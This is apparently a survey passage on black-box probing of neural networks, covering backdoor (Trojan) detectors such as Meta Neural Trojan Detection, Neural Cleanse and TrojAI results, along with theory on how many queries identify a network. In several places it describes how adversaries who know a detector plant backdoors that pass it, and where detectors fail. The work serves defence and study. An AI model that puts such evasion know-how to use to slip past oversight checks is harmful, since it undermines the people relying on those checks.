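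*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), a survey that covers both methods, likewise describes them as requiring a lot of computation to prepare but very fast to use. Because the response vectors must have the same length, a detector built for ten-class networks can't check a network with 43 classes.

### Attacks and architectures outside the population

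Sampling attacks at random is only useful if the detector also works on attacks outside the sample. Xu and colleagues tested several kinds:

- **Trigger shapes:** They used shapes such as an apple, a heart and a watermark, most of which cover far more pixels than the sampled patches. The AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on MNIST and between 0.89 and 0.98 on CIFAR-10.
- **Attack goals:** All the sampled attacks send every triggered input to one class. An attack that instead moves each class to the next one gave an AUC of 0.99 or higher on all three tasks where it worked.
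- **Methods of planting the backdoor:** One attack modifies a finished network without access to its training data. Another plants a backdoor that stays inactive until the user adapts the network to a new task. The AUC for these was between 0.93 and 1.00.
- **Training data:** They trained the population on similar data from another source. For digits, the AUC stayed at about 0.99. For photographs, they had to use rockets in place of aeroplanes and camels in place of horses, and the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for patches and from 0.95 to 0.94 for blended triggers.

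Xu and colleagues tested whether the detector works on architectures it wasn't trained on, using networks that tell dogs from cats. They chose six well-known designs and held out each in turn, training the detector on the other five. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Each design had only 32 test networks, so the differences between designs mean little, but all six scores are clearly better than guessing. The detector trained on only 64 networks of each design, and Xu and colleagues expect that more would help.

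### What the classifier responds to

Some of this evidence fits the idea that probes collect trigger-like features. Optimised probes beat noise by a wide margin, and they detect backdoors whose triggers no network in the population had. Xu and colleagues found small local patterns in their optimised MNIST probes, as expected if most triggers in the population were small patches. The probes for the version trained on clean networks looked more like digits. But neither study reports a direct test, such as checking whether a backdoored network's response to the probes favours its trigger's target class.

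The success with large, unfamiliar triggers is harder to explain this way, because a probe full of small patches should not resemble a heart or a watermark very closely. Planting a backdoor may instead change how a network responds to inputs in general. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, show how this could happen in a network's last layer, which computes the score for class $i$ as

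$$z_i=w_i\cdot f(x)+b_i,$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation of the layer before. Training on poisoned images pushes up the weights $w_t$ or the bias $b_t$ of the target class $t$. If $b_t$ rises by 0.5, the score for that class rises by 0.5 on every input, with or without the trigger. Yu and colleagues found such traces in most of the attacks they examined, though the form varied. In some networks the target class had unusually large weights, and in others it had the largest bias.

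Side effects like these would explain why noise worked on heavily poisoned MNIST networks. They would also make detection less reliable than the AUCs suggest, since a backdoor can exist without them and other differences in training could produce similar ones.

### Independent tests of Meta Neural Trojan Detection

Those other differences mattered a great deal when Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) re-ran the method with its published code in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. They used the same kinds of attack as the original study and did not deliberately try to evade detection.

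The first problem they found is in judging a single network. The AUC measures only how a detector ranks networks, but a user with one network needs a threshold score for rejecting it. The published code sets this threshold from the scores of the test networks, which a real user would not have. When Qiu and colleagues used the median score of the population instead, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. For one MNIST classifier, the median was −4.7 in the population and about 16 among the test networks. Presumably almost every test network scored above the threshold, so the detector rejected clean and backdoored ones alike. A user with some trusted networks, trained in the same way as the target, could set a better threshold, but few users will have them.

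The second problem is more serious because it also affects the ranking. Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test networks had trained for only four epochs (passes through the data). When Qiu and colleagues trained the clean networks for eight epochs and kept the backdoored ones at four, the AUC for patch triggers fell from 0.96 to about 0.50. Using smaller batches or more data for the clean networks had a similar effect. In each case, the clean networks were more fully trained, and the classifier scored them higher, as if they had backdoors.

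Qiu and colleagues conclude that the classifier probably responds to how fully a network has been trained rather than to the backdoor specifically. Networks quickly learn to respond to a trigger, so in a population of half-trained networks, the backdoored ones may look more fully trained. This would be another case of a classifier learning an incidental property of the networks it was trained on.

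They also fully trained 40 larger networks, half of them with backdoors. The AUC was 0.43 when both halves trained for 50 epochs. It fell to 0.13 when the clean half trained for 100, meaning the detector usually scored a clean network higher than a backdoored one. These networks had a different architecture from the population, which could explain some of the failure at 50 epochs but not the further drop, since only the length of training changed.

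This also casts doubt on some of the original transfer results. An attack that modifies a finished network trains it further, so the high scores for that attack could partly reflect the extra training. But the finding doesn't show that all probing for backdoors fails. Qiu and colleagues did not test the litmus patterns, and Kolouri and colleagues had trained their networks to near the best accuracy for each dataset, which may have made it less likely that extra training would be mistaken for a backdoor. An obvious remedy is to vary the length of training within the population so that it no longer predicts the label.

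Qiu and colleagues examined three detectors and judged Meta Neural Trojan Detection the least robust. They also pointed out that 14 hours of preparation is longer than it takes to train many networks from scratch. That objection applies less to users with little data, who couldn't train a good network even with unlimited time.

### Adversaries who know the detector

Both 2019 studies considered an adversary who fully knows the detector, including the probes and the classifier's weights. In both, such an adversary could produce a backdoored network that passed the check. Kolouri and colleagues consider this much access often impractical. They also noticed that these networks still responded differently from clean ones, so a more complex classifier might have caught them.

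The simplest protection is to keep the detector secret. Xu and colleagues' version with a frozen random classifier doesn't need this secrecy, because the investigator can draw new random weights and retune the probes for each check. Even an adversary who knows the whole procedure can't know which weights will be drawn. The investigator reuses the same population of networks, so a new detector takes minutes to prepare rather than hours, and one detector can check a whole batch of networks.

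Against a simulated adversary who had prepared for this version, the detector's AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 on the nine tasks and averaged 0.89, down from 0.96 with no adversary. Randomisation therefore restored most of the detector's power against this adversary, though one with more time or a better strategy might reduce it further.

Theory gives reasons to expect this contest to continue. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) gives a formal statistical definition of backdoor detection and concludes that, under very general assumptions, no detector can work against every attack without some knowledge of the adversary. A detector therefore has to assume something about the data or the attack. Jumbo learning, for example, uses a random sample based on a guess about what attackers will do. Evaluations should let the attacker adapt to the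 detector, but not let the detector adapt to the attacker. The result does not rule out useful detectors for known kinds of attack.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

The largest test of backdoor detectors so far is TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored networks, from image classifiers to language models. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) name two main strategies that emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion, neither of which uses a fixed set of optimised probes.

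Weight analysis also trains a classifier on a labelled population of networks, but it represents each network by statistics of its weights, such as each layer's mean, largest value and singular values, instead of by a response vector. In seven rounds of TrojAI, one such detector had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.99. It did best on some of the malware detectors and game-playing agents, and worst on another set of malware detectors and on networks that locate objects in images. Reese and colleagues report that the approach works best on small models and considerably less well on large ones, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

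Trigger inversion searches the target network itself for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early example, finds for each class the smallest change that moves images of all other classes into it. A backdoor acts as a shortcut to its target class, so the change for that class should be unusually small. If $s_i$ is the size of the change for class $i$ and $M$ is the median size, the method computes

$$A=\frac{\lvert \min_i s_i-M\rvert}{1.4826\times\operatorname{median}_i\lvert s_i-M\rvert}$$

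and flags the network if $A$ is above 2. For sizes of 50, 52, 48, 51 and 12, the median is 50 and the median deviation is 2, so $A$ is 12.8. With only two classes, both sizes are equally far from the median, so $A$ is always 0.67 and the method never flags anything, as Qiu and colleagues point out.

Investigators must choose fixed probes that will work for triggers they have never seen, whereas trigger inversion produces new inputs for each network. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as models grew. But it is slow and usually requires gradients through the target network, which query access does not provide.

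Several of the programme's lessons match what Qiu and colleagues found. Detectors easily overfitted to the networks from a given round, and many were extremely sensitive to training settings such as learning rate and number of epochs. Some clean networks also caused false alarms because they had learned shortcuts that act like triggers, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" Trojans. They are a problem for any detector that looks for trigger-like behaviour, since the behaviour is real even though nobody planted it.

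Other evaluations report similar weaknesses. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested three detectors and found that detection depended heavily on how intensively the attacker had trained the backdoor. On one dataset, the accuracy of a detector that classifies weight statistics fell from 100% to 0%. They suggest including a wider range of training intensities in the population. *Lie Detector* (2025) reports that several existing detectors wrongly flagged up to 50% of clean models, and that some that worked on one kind of image model failed on models that combine images with language.

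Yu and colleagues' own detector, DFBScanner, is a recent example of reading the weights instead of running the network. It computes up to 62 statistics for each class from the last layer alone, combines them into one score per class, and compares these scores with the average for clean networks. On a benchmark of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers, it took about a millisecond per network, caught 97.2% of the backdoors, and wrongly flagged two clean networks. On a larger set, it caught the same share but wrongly flagged 4.2% of the clean networks.

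Seven other detectors did much worse on the smaller benchmark. Six caught between 22% and 64% of the backdoors, and the seventh caught 88% but also flagged 59% of the clean networks. DFBScanner may have done better partly because Yu and colleagues chose its statistics and thresholds for each dataset and architecture using about 1,000 labelled networks. Like probing, it therefore depends on a labelled population. They mention litmus patterns and Meta Neural Trojan Detection as earlier work but didn't test either, so the benchmark doesn't show how fixed probes would do against the same attacks.

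Reese and colleagues consider backdoor detection unsolved for large language models. The number of possible inputs is enormous, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed string of words. However, they found that small linear classifiers could detect Trojan behaviour from a language model's hidden activations, often most easily in the early to middle layers. The results depended on how the attacker had planted the backdoor, and the method needs access to the model's activations, not just its outputs.

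## How many queries determine a network

The number of probes an investigator needs depends on what they already know about the target and what they want to find out. If they know the target computes one of a list of functions, the probes only have to tell those functions apart. If they know only its architecture, the weights could have any values, so the probes have to single out one function from infinitely many. Predicting one property can take far fewer probes than identifying the function, because the probes don't have to separate functions that share the property.

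The first two problems still matter for the third. Probes that identify the function also determine every property that depends only on the function, so the number needed to identify the function is an upper limit on the number needed to predict such a property. Predicting the property often takes far fewer probes.

### Picking a function from a list

Herrmann and colleagues consider an investigator who has a list of $n$ distinct functions and can query one of them as a black box. The functions take whole numbers as inputs and always return an answer. The investigator can work out in advance what each function returns for any input, and then needs at most $n-1$ queries to identify the function in the box.

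To prove this, we pick any two functions on the list. They differ on at least one input, and that input splits the list into two groups: the functions that return the same output as the first one, and those that don't. We split each group in the same way until every group contains a single function. Each split adds one group, so reaching $n$ groups takes $n-1$ splits and at most $n-1$ different inputs. Any two functions end up in different groups, so they differ on at least one of these inputs. The investigator can choose all the inputs before making any queries, as in ordinary black-box probing.

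Many lists need far fewer queries. If each function on the list returns a different constant, a single query identifies the function. But some lists need all $n-1$. Let the $i$-th function return 0 for the input $i$ and return every other positive number unchanged. The query 3 then gives 0 for the third function and 3 for all the others, so an answer of 3 rules out only one function. In the worst case, an investigator needs $n-1$ queries, even when choosing each one based on earlier answers. Networks that differ only in an unknown backdoor trigger pose much the same problem.

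### Choosing queries in the light of earlier answers

For other lists, choosing queries adaptively can take exponentially fewer queries than using a fixed set. Herrmann and colleagues, who call this interactive probing, prove it using simple artificial languages. In a small version, every string consists of some number $n$ of a's, followed by b's, c's and d's in that order. For each of the last three letters, the language determines whether there are $n+1$ or $n+2$ copies, which gives eight possible languages.

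The black box contains a function for one of these languages. It takes the beginning of a string and returns the letters that may come next. If the string is already complete, or if no string in the language begins that way, it returns nothing.

An adaptive investigator can always identify the language with three queries. The investigator starts with a single a, so that each of the other letters must appear two or three times. The query "abb" returns c if the language has two b's and b if it has three. If it returns c, the next query is "abbcc", which returns d if there are two c's and c if there are three. If there are three, the last query is "abbcccdd", which returns d if there are three d's and nothing if there are two.

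The investigator's choices form a decision tree:

| Letter to count | Queries in the tree | Queries on any one path |
|---|---|---|
| b | abb | 1 |
| c | abbcc, abbbcc | 1 |
| d | abbccdd, abbcccdd, abbbccdd, abbbcccdd | 1 |

A fixed set of queries has to cover every possible case. A query reveals the number of d's only if it contains the right numbers of b's and c's; otherwise it returns nothing. There are four combinations of those numbers, so counting the d's takes four queries. Two more, "abbcc" and "abbbcc", determine the numbers of b's and c's, for a total of six.

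Each extra letter adds one adaptive query but doubles the number of fixed queries needed for the last letter. With 21 letters, an adaptive investigator needs 20 queries, while a fixed set needs at least $2^{19}$, or 524,288. In the general version, each of $k-1$ letters has $M$ possible counts. The published proof puts the number of fixed queries at $M^{k-1}-M^2$, which is slightly too low (4 instead of 6 in the example above). The conclusion still holds, because the last letter alone requires $M^{k-2}(M-1)$ fixed queries, while the number of adaptive queries grows only in proportion to $Mk$.

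### Recurrent networks on formal languages and rotated digits

Herrmann and colleagues tested both kinds of probing on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They built two populations, each from 1,000 training runs with snapshots saved at nine points. Every network had two layers of 32 hidden units each.

In the first population, each network learned to generate strings from one of 216 languages of the kind used in the proof. These languages have four letters, and each of the last three letters has six possible offsets. In the second population, each network learned to classify MNIST digits, each presented as a sequence of 49 small tiles. Each network's digits were all rotated by the same angle, which differed from network to network.

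The fixed method learns eight sequences of probes and sends the same ones to every network. In the adaptive method, another LSTM reads the target's outputs so far and produces the next probes. As with other optimised probes, training this LSTM requires gradients through the networks in the population.

Each method compressed a network into 16 numbers, and a second network, the emulator, imitated the original using only those numbers. The table shows the emulator's loss on networks trained on new tasks, averaged over 15 runs (lower is better). The first four methods read the weights.

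| Method | Formal languages | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics of each layer | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Flattened weights | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| Transformer reading each neuron's weights | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| Architecture that ignores neuron order | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Fixed probes | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Adaptive probes | 0.015 | 0.017 |

Adaptive probes did best on the languages, although training was unstable and the results varied widely. The 95% confidence interval for adaptive probes was 0.008 to 0.022, which overlaps the 0.019 to 0.029 for fixed probes. The difference was clearer in the emulator's behaviour. It needed adaptive probes to generate correct strings about as reliably as the networks it was imitating. Adapting the probes made no difference on the rotated digits.

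This agrees with the theory, but the language task was a favourable test because it is almost the same as the task in the proof. Fixed probes also did better than the proof might suggest. When a trained network receives an impossible string, it still returns probabilities for the next letter rather than nothing, and these may reveal something about its language.

The learned adaptive probes looked much like the strategy in the proof. For a language whose shortest string has nine letters, training produced sequences that spelled out real strings from the language when they were 12, 22 or 42 probes long, but nothing useful when they were seven long. The best of the 15 runs reached a very low loss however many sequences it used, so one sequence was enough in principle, but using more made training more reliable.

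Herrmann and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which language or rotation a network had learned. When the classifiers took the 16 numbers from the emulation task as input, adaptive probes were clearly best for languages, and both kinds of probing beat the weight-reading methods for rotations. When everything was trained from scratch on the labels, fixed probes were best for rotations and adaptive ones did worse. An adaptive method can ignore the network's outputs and behave like a fixed one, so the cause must be training rather than a lack of information. They suspect that labels alone give too little feedback for learning good sequences of queries.

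For simpler properties, such as accuracy and the number of training steps, the most consistent method was the weight-reading architecture that ignores neuron order.

### Identifying any network of a given architecture

A list of functions is a reasonable model of a population, but a new target will almost never exactly match a network on the list. Sarangi and colleagues therefore ask how many probes identify a function when the weights can take any values. If the network has $q$ weights and biases, and its output is an analytic function of its inputs and parameters, then $2q+1$ probes are enough. Almost every choice of that many probes works, and the same probes work for every target. If two networks with this architecture give the same outputs on all the probes, they compute the same function everywhere.

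A function is analytic if near every point it equals a convergent power series. An analytic function of one variable that is zero on any interval is zero everywhere, so two analytic networks that agree over a whole region agree everywhere. Networks with tanh, sigmoid or sine activations are analytic, but ReLU networks are not, because ReLU has a corner at zero.

It may seem natural that about $q$ measurements should determine $q$ unknowns, just as $n+1$ values determine a polynomial of degree $n$. The extra factor of two comes from having to separate every pair of functions, including pairs with very different weights. Take a single neuron with a sine activation and one adjustable weight,

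$$f_\theta(x)=\sin(\theta x).$$

With two probes, the response vector traces a curve in the plane as $\theta$ varies. The curve can cross itself, and where two different functions meet at a crossing, the probes can't distinguish them. With probes at 1 and $\sqrt2$, for example, the weights 0.1906 and 6.4738 both give the response vector $(0.189, 0.266)$. A third probe at 0.5 separates them, because one function returns 0.095 there and the other −0.095. A curve in three-dimensional space usually doesn't cross itself, and by the theorem, almost any three probes separate all the different functions in this family.

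The general proof counts dimensions. Suppose each probe has $d$ coordinates, and take two parameter settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ that compute different functions. Their difference, $f(p;\theta_1)-f(p;\theta_2)$, is analytic and not zero everywhere, so the probes that miss it form a set with at most $d-1$ dimensions, like a curve in a plane. A set of $N$ probes that all miss the difference therefore has at most $N(d-1)$ degrees of freedom. Choosing the pair $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ adds $2q$ more. The probe sets that fail for at least one pair thus have dimension at most

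$$N(d-1)+2q=Nd-(N-2q).$$

The space of all probe sets has dimension $Nd$. When $N=2q+1$, the probe sets that fail form a subset of dimension at most $Nd-1$, so a randomly drawn probe set fails with probability zero.

This argument is older than black-box probing. Sontag used it in *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification* for systems such as chemical reactions inside cells. In one example, five unknown constants govern the production of an enzyme, and measurements at 11 random times are enough to learn everything such measurements could reveal about them. Sontag also showed that $r$ well-chosen experiments are enough to separate parameter values close to a typical one, so the additional experiments are needed to separate values that are far apart. Sarangi and colleagues derive their result from a general theorem about analytic functions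 that appears in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (2023).

The bound is nearly the best possible for a guarantee this general. Sarangi and colleagues constructed networks with sine activations for which a whole region of probe sets of size $2q-2$ fails, which rules out a guarantee for almost every set of that size. Fewer probes may still be enough for some activation functions, or when the probes are carefully chosen.

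### From the function to its properties

A second theorem extends the result from identifying functions to predicting their properties. It assumes that the inputs and parameters lie in bounded, closed ranges and that the property changes continuously with the function. Then, for any margin of error, some MLP can predict the property from the $2q+1$ outputs to within that margin for every network in the family.

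The proof uses the fact that the response vector identifies the function and therefore determines the property. The bounded ranges ensure that the map from response vector to property is continuous, and a large enough MLP can approximate any continuous map on such a range.

The theorem covers only properties that change continuously with a network's outputs. Average loss on a test set qualifies, but accuracy doesn't, because it jumps when the top two classes tie and the prediction flips. Yes-or-no properties also jump, unless a gap separates the networks that have the property from those that don't. The theorem also doesn't cover properties that can differ between two networks computing the same function, such as their internal mechanism.

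### Counting probes, with and without hidden layers

Take a tanh network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and one output, the same size as the networks in the MNIST INR benchmark. The number of weights and biases is

$$q=(2\cdot32+32)+(32\cdot32+32)+(32+1)=1{,}185,$$

so output-only probing needs at most 2,371 probes. An analytic network with as many weights as those in CIFAR10-GS would need up to 9,941. Kahana and colleagues used 128 probes on both benchmarks.

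If the investigator can also record the hidden activations, Sarangi and colleagues prove that one probe more than the width of the widest layer, not counting the output, is enough. For the tanh network this is 33. The reason is that each layer becomes a separate problem with known inputs and outputs. A layer computes $x_{i+1}=\sigma(W_ix_i+b_i)$, and since tanh has an inverse,

$$\sigma^{-1}(x_{i+1})=W_ix_i+b_i.$$

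The investigator knows $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$, so the equations for the weights are linear. A neuron in the second hidden layer has 32 incoming weights and one bias. Each probe gives one equation for these 33 unknowns, so 33 probes determine the weights and bias themselves, not only the function.

Recording all 65 neurons takes fewer queries but nearly as much information, since 33 probes give 2,145 numbers, compared with the 2,371 outputs.

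The theorem holds for almost all parameter values. It fails, for example, when two neurons in a layer have identical incoming weights, because their activations are always equal and no probe can show how the next layer divides its weight between them. The theorem also requires an activation function that never gives the same output for two different inputs, which excludes sine. It therefore doesn't directly cover the INRs that Sarangi and colleagues tested, which use sine activations.

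Transformers need a different argument. Sarangi and colleagues consider transformers made only of attention layers, which move information between tokens. In a single-token input, the token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and the output depends only on the matrix that transforms the token. Simple equations determine this matrix, and longer inputs then reveal the attention weights. With token vectors of length $d$ and at most $h$ attention heads per layer, $d(2h+1)+1$ probes with hidden access are enough for almost all parameter values.

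They tested this on a two-layer stack with $d=4$ and $h=2$ by training a new network to match the recorded responses. With hidden access, the theorem gives 21 probes, but nine were enough in practice. With outputs only, the general bound gives 193 probes, but about 31 were enough. This gap is large partly because each probe returned a whole matrix of numbers, while the general bound counts probes and ignores how many numbers each one returns.

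### ReLU networks can hide a difference from any finite set of probes

For ReLU networks, no finite number of probes identifies every function. Sarangi and colleagues prove this with a "hat" made from three neurons, such as

$$h(x)=\max(0,x-0.5)-2\max(0,x-1)+\max(0,x-1.5).$$

This function is zero up to $x=0.5$, rises to 0.5 at $x=1$, falls back to zero at $x=1.5$, and stays there. At $x=2$, it equals $1.5-2+0.5=0$.

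The earlier example used probes at $-1$, $0$ and $2$. The hat is zero at all three, so $|x|$ and $|x|+h(x)$ both have the response vector $(1,0,2)$ but differ by 0.5 at $x=1$. Adding a probe at 1 detects this hat but would miss a narrower one between 0.2 and 0.4. Any finite set of probes leaves gaps, and three neurons are always enough to build a hat that fits inside a gap.

Smoothness alone doesn't solve the problem. Sontag gives an example of a one-parameter family that is infinitely differentiable but not analytic, and whose parameter no finite set of experiments can identify. The response is zero for every input below the parameter and nonzero above it, so any two parameters larger than all the tested inputs give the same outputs.

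Liu and colleagues' exact recovery of ReLU architectures is consistent with the theorem because they used adaptive queries and succeeded on the networks they tested, not on every possible ReLU network.

Sarangi and colleagues replace exact identification of ReLU networks with an approximate guarantee. Suppose the investigator draws $N$ probes at random from some distribution of inputs. For a given target, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network of the same architecture that matches the target on all the probes also matches it on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs from that distribution. For outputs alone, this holds when

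$$N\ge\frac{6}{\epsilon}\left(qL\ln\frac{48eL(H+1)}{\epsilon}+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of hidden neurons, and the allowed parameter values are bounded.

Many random probes will probably hit a wide hat, and a hat narrow enough for them to miss affects few inputs. The formula turns this into a guarantee for every possible network at once, so it calls for a very large number of probes. For a ReLU network of the same size as the tanh network above, with $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, it gives about 5.6 million. The corresponding formula with hidden access gives about 1.6 million. These numbers are sufficient, but far fewer probes would probably be enough.

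The guarantee also depends on the distribution. A backdoor that responds to one input in a million, or only to inputs the distribution never produces, could lie entirely within the allowed 5%.

### Why identification doesn't guarantee a good classifier

The identification theorems assume exact outputs, but different analytic networks can have almost equal outputs at the probes. If each ReLU in the hat is replaced with $\ln(1+e^{100x})/100$, an analytic function with almost the same shape, the new hat is still about 0.49 high at $x=1$, but its values at the three probes are below $10^{-23}$. If the rest of the network has outputs of around 1, 64-bit arithmetic rounds away anything smaller than about $10^{-16}$. The theorem guarantees that enough probes will separate the two functions, but rounding may remove the difference from the recorded outputs. Noise, or an interface that returns only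 a few decimal places, makes the problem worse.

Even with perfect measurements, the investigator still has to find the function that fits them. Sarangi and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce a small tanh network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four neurons. The copies became essentially exact with enough probes when training used the hidden activations, but they improved slowly and still had much larger errors when it used outputs alone. Training on outputs alone did not produce a good copy of a ReLU network with many sharp corners. Gradient descent can fail to find a solution that the measurements determine, and can also settle on another function that fits the probes well but not perfectly.

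The theorem about properties guarantees that a suitable MLP exists but doesn't limit its size. Two networks with different properties may have nearly identical response vectors, and the classifier then has to turn a tiny difference in its input into a large difference in its prediction. Sarangi and colleagues state that their results concern classifiers that can grow as large as necessary, not the fixed-size ones they trained.

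It also does not help an investigator choose the right MLP from examples. Suppose someone labels each of 1,000 functions by tossing a coin. A good set of probes identifies every function, but an investigator who learns 900 of the labels can still only guess the other 100. Real properties are less arbitrary, so similar networks tend to have similar labels, but only experiments can show how many labelled networks the investigator needs. Better identification would not necessarily fix the poor results that Li and colleagues got on networks trained on unfamiliar data, either.

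### Why 16 to 128 probes can still be enough

Sarangi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are much larger than the number of probes used in practice, and they don't assume that their learned probes identify the networks. The success of small probe sets therefore needs another explanation.

Predicting a property of a network doesn't require identifying the function it computes. For example, confidence alone can rank CNNs by accuracy fairly well, and a fraction of the pixels is enough to recognise a digit. The theorems, by contrast, cover every continuous property, including those that depend on the finest details of the function.

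The theorems also cover every setting of the weights, but training produces only some of them. A trained network could have a hat that fits between the probes, but nothing in training particularly favours one. Sarangi and colleagues note that the ReLU network they found so hard to copy was atypical, because randomly initialised and trained networks rarely have so many sharp corners. This argument doesn't apply to backdoors, because an attacker plants them on purpose.

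If the functions in a population depended analytically on only $r$ numbers, $2r+1$ probes would identify them, however many weights the networks had. Fifteen probes would be enough for seven numbers, and 127 for 63. Real populations don't fit this description exactly, because every training run starts from thousands of random weights that have some effect on the function. But if most of the variation comes from a few factors, such as the image an INR stores or the settings used to train a CNN, a small set of probes could capture nearly all of it. Neither Herrmann and colleagues nor Sarangi and colleagues measured how many such factors their populations have.

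## Accuracy and cost compared with methods that read the weights

On most shared benchmarks, a simple classifier using a network's outputs on 128 probes beats the methods that read its weights, but it falls behind on a few. Two studies from 2026 have changed the ranking. One improves on output-only probing by also recording the hidden layers, and the other uses a method that reads only the weights.

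### How parameter-based methods work

The simplest method, StatNN, computes seven statistics for each layer's weights and seven for its biases. *The Reference Matters* uses the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and three quartiles. For a CNN with four layers, this gives the 56 statistics that Unterthiner and colleagues used to predict accuracy. The statistics don't show which weights belong to the same neuron. This matters little for predicting accuracy but a great deal for INRs, where StatNN identifies the digit only 39.8% of the time.

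Other methods keep every weight and build the symmetry into their own layers. Take the matrix $W$ of weights between two hidden layers. Let $R_i$ be the average of row $i$, $C_j$ the average of column $j$, and $M$ the average of the whole matrix. A layer that respects permutation can compute

$$W'_{ij}=a\,W_{ij}+b\,R_i+c\,C_j+d\,M,$$

with the same four learned numbers for every weight. If $W$ has rows $(1,3)$ and $(5,7)$, and $a=b=1$ and $c=d=0$, the new rows are $(3,5)$ and $(11,13)$. Swapping the rows of $W$ swaps the new rows and changes nothing else. After several such layers, with nonlinear functions between them, the method averages over all the neurons, and the result no longer depends on their order.

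Full versions also pass averages between neighbouring layers, as in Navon and colleagues' method and the Neural Functional Networks (NFNs) of Allan Zhou and others. A later version, the Neural Functional Transformer (NFT), uses attention instead of plain averages. All these methods require every network to have the same architecture.

Graph methods, which treat neurons as nodes and weights as connections, don't have this restriction. Each node starts with its neuron's bias. In every round, it updates its state using messages from its neighbours, which depend on their states and the connecting weights. All nodes can follow the same rule, so their order and number don't matter. Kofinas and colleagues' Neural Graphs is the usual example. ScaleGMN, by Ioannis Kalogeropoulos and others, also accounts for changes such as doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights.

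Message passing resembles running the network, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* that a node can update before it receives the previous neuron's activation. For example, a network with one neuron per layer might compute $1+5(2+3x)$, leaving out the nonlinear function. In the first round, the second node combines its own bias with its neighbour's and gets $1+5\cdot2=11$. The first neuron's activation, $2+3x$, arrives only in the next round. To use it correctly, the second node would need its original bias of 1, which it can't recover from the 11 without the other term in the sum.

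Wu and colleagues' DNG-Encoder avoids this by processing the layers in order, as the network does. It classified CIFAR-10 photographs from their INRs with 54.0% accuracy, compared with 44.7% for the better of two versions of Neural Graphs without probes. On Wild Park it raised tau from 0.817 to 0.874. Reading the weights therefore works better when the method more closely imitates the network's computation, which probing performs directly.

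### Adding probe responses to a graph

Neural Graphs can optionally include each neuron's activations on learned probes, and Kahana and colleagues tested it with and without them. Every method in the table that uses probes uses 128.

| Benchmark | StatNN | Neural Graphs, no probes | Neural Graphs with probes | Directly optimised probes alone | ProbeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST INR (accuracy) | 0.398 | 0.923 | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.984 |
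| Fashion-MNIST INR (accuracy) | 0.418 | 0.727 | 0.745 | 0.808 | 0.877 |
| CIFAR10-GS (tau) | 0.914 | 0.935 | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR10 Wild Park (tau) | 0.719 | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.889 | 0.932 |

Adding probes helps most on Wild Park, where 64 of them raise tau from 0.817 to 0.888 and reduce the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 9.2% to 5.6%. But 64 directly optimised probes without a graph reach 0.885, so the graph adds almost nothing to them. On Fashion-MNIST, probes alone beat the combination by six points, although the combined method has both the weights and the hidden activations. The combination clearly beats directly optimised probes alone only on MNIST.

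Wu and colleagues described probe responses as a shortcut that leaks information from the forward pass into the graph, and removed them when comparing graph designs. This is reasonable for such a comparison, but an investigator who only wants a good prediction has no reason to avoid probe responses.

### Where output-only probing leads

On Fashion-MNIST INRs, ProbeGen scores 0.877, while ScaleGMN, the best parameter-based method in the comparison by Sarangi and colleagues, scores 0.808. Optimising the probes explains only part of this lead, since 128 random points already score 0.856. The gap is wider on CIFAR-10 INRs, at 0.570 to 0.388. INR tasks favour probing because every probe returns part of the image, which a parameter-based method has to work out from the weights.

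That explanation can't account for ProbeGen's lead on Wild Park (0.932 against 0.817 for Neural Graphs without probes and 0.874 for DNG-Encoder), because no single output of a CNN reveals its accuracy. The variety of architectures is a likelier reason. A graph method has to learn how weights in differently shaped networks relate to accuracy, while the response vector has the same form for every architecture. On CIFAR10-GS, where all the networks share one architecture, ProbeGen leads ScaleGMN by only 0.957 to 0.941. Its lead over the best NFN is about as small on two similar sets of CNNs, trained on MNIST (0.954 to 0.942) and Fashion-MNIST (0.947 to 0.935).

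### Computing cost

Kahana and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations that ProbeGen and Neural Graphs need for a batch of 64 networks, using 128 probes for both methods.

| Benchmark | ProbeGen | Neural Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST INR | 0.02 billion | 63.40 billion |
| CIFAR10-GS | 3.41 billion | 94.56 billion |

ProbeGen needs about 3,000 times fewer operations on the INRs and 28 times fewer on the CNNs. The figures are plausible. Each of these INRs performs 1,120 multiplications and about as many additions per point, so running 64 of them on 128 points takes about 18 million operations.

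That estimate also suggests that the table covers a single forward pass. If so, it leaves out the compute used for training and for producing the population. The table also includes only one competing method, with probes added to it. StatNN, which computes a few averages and percentiles per layer, would presumably need very little compute, and it still achieves a tau of 0.914 on CIFAR10-GS.

Operation counts are also a poor guide to running time. Sarangi and colleagues timed six methods on the 55,000 MNIST INRs in the training set:

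| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| NFN | 91 seconds |
| MLP on the flat weights | 103 seconds |
| ProbeGen | 109 seconds |
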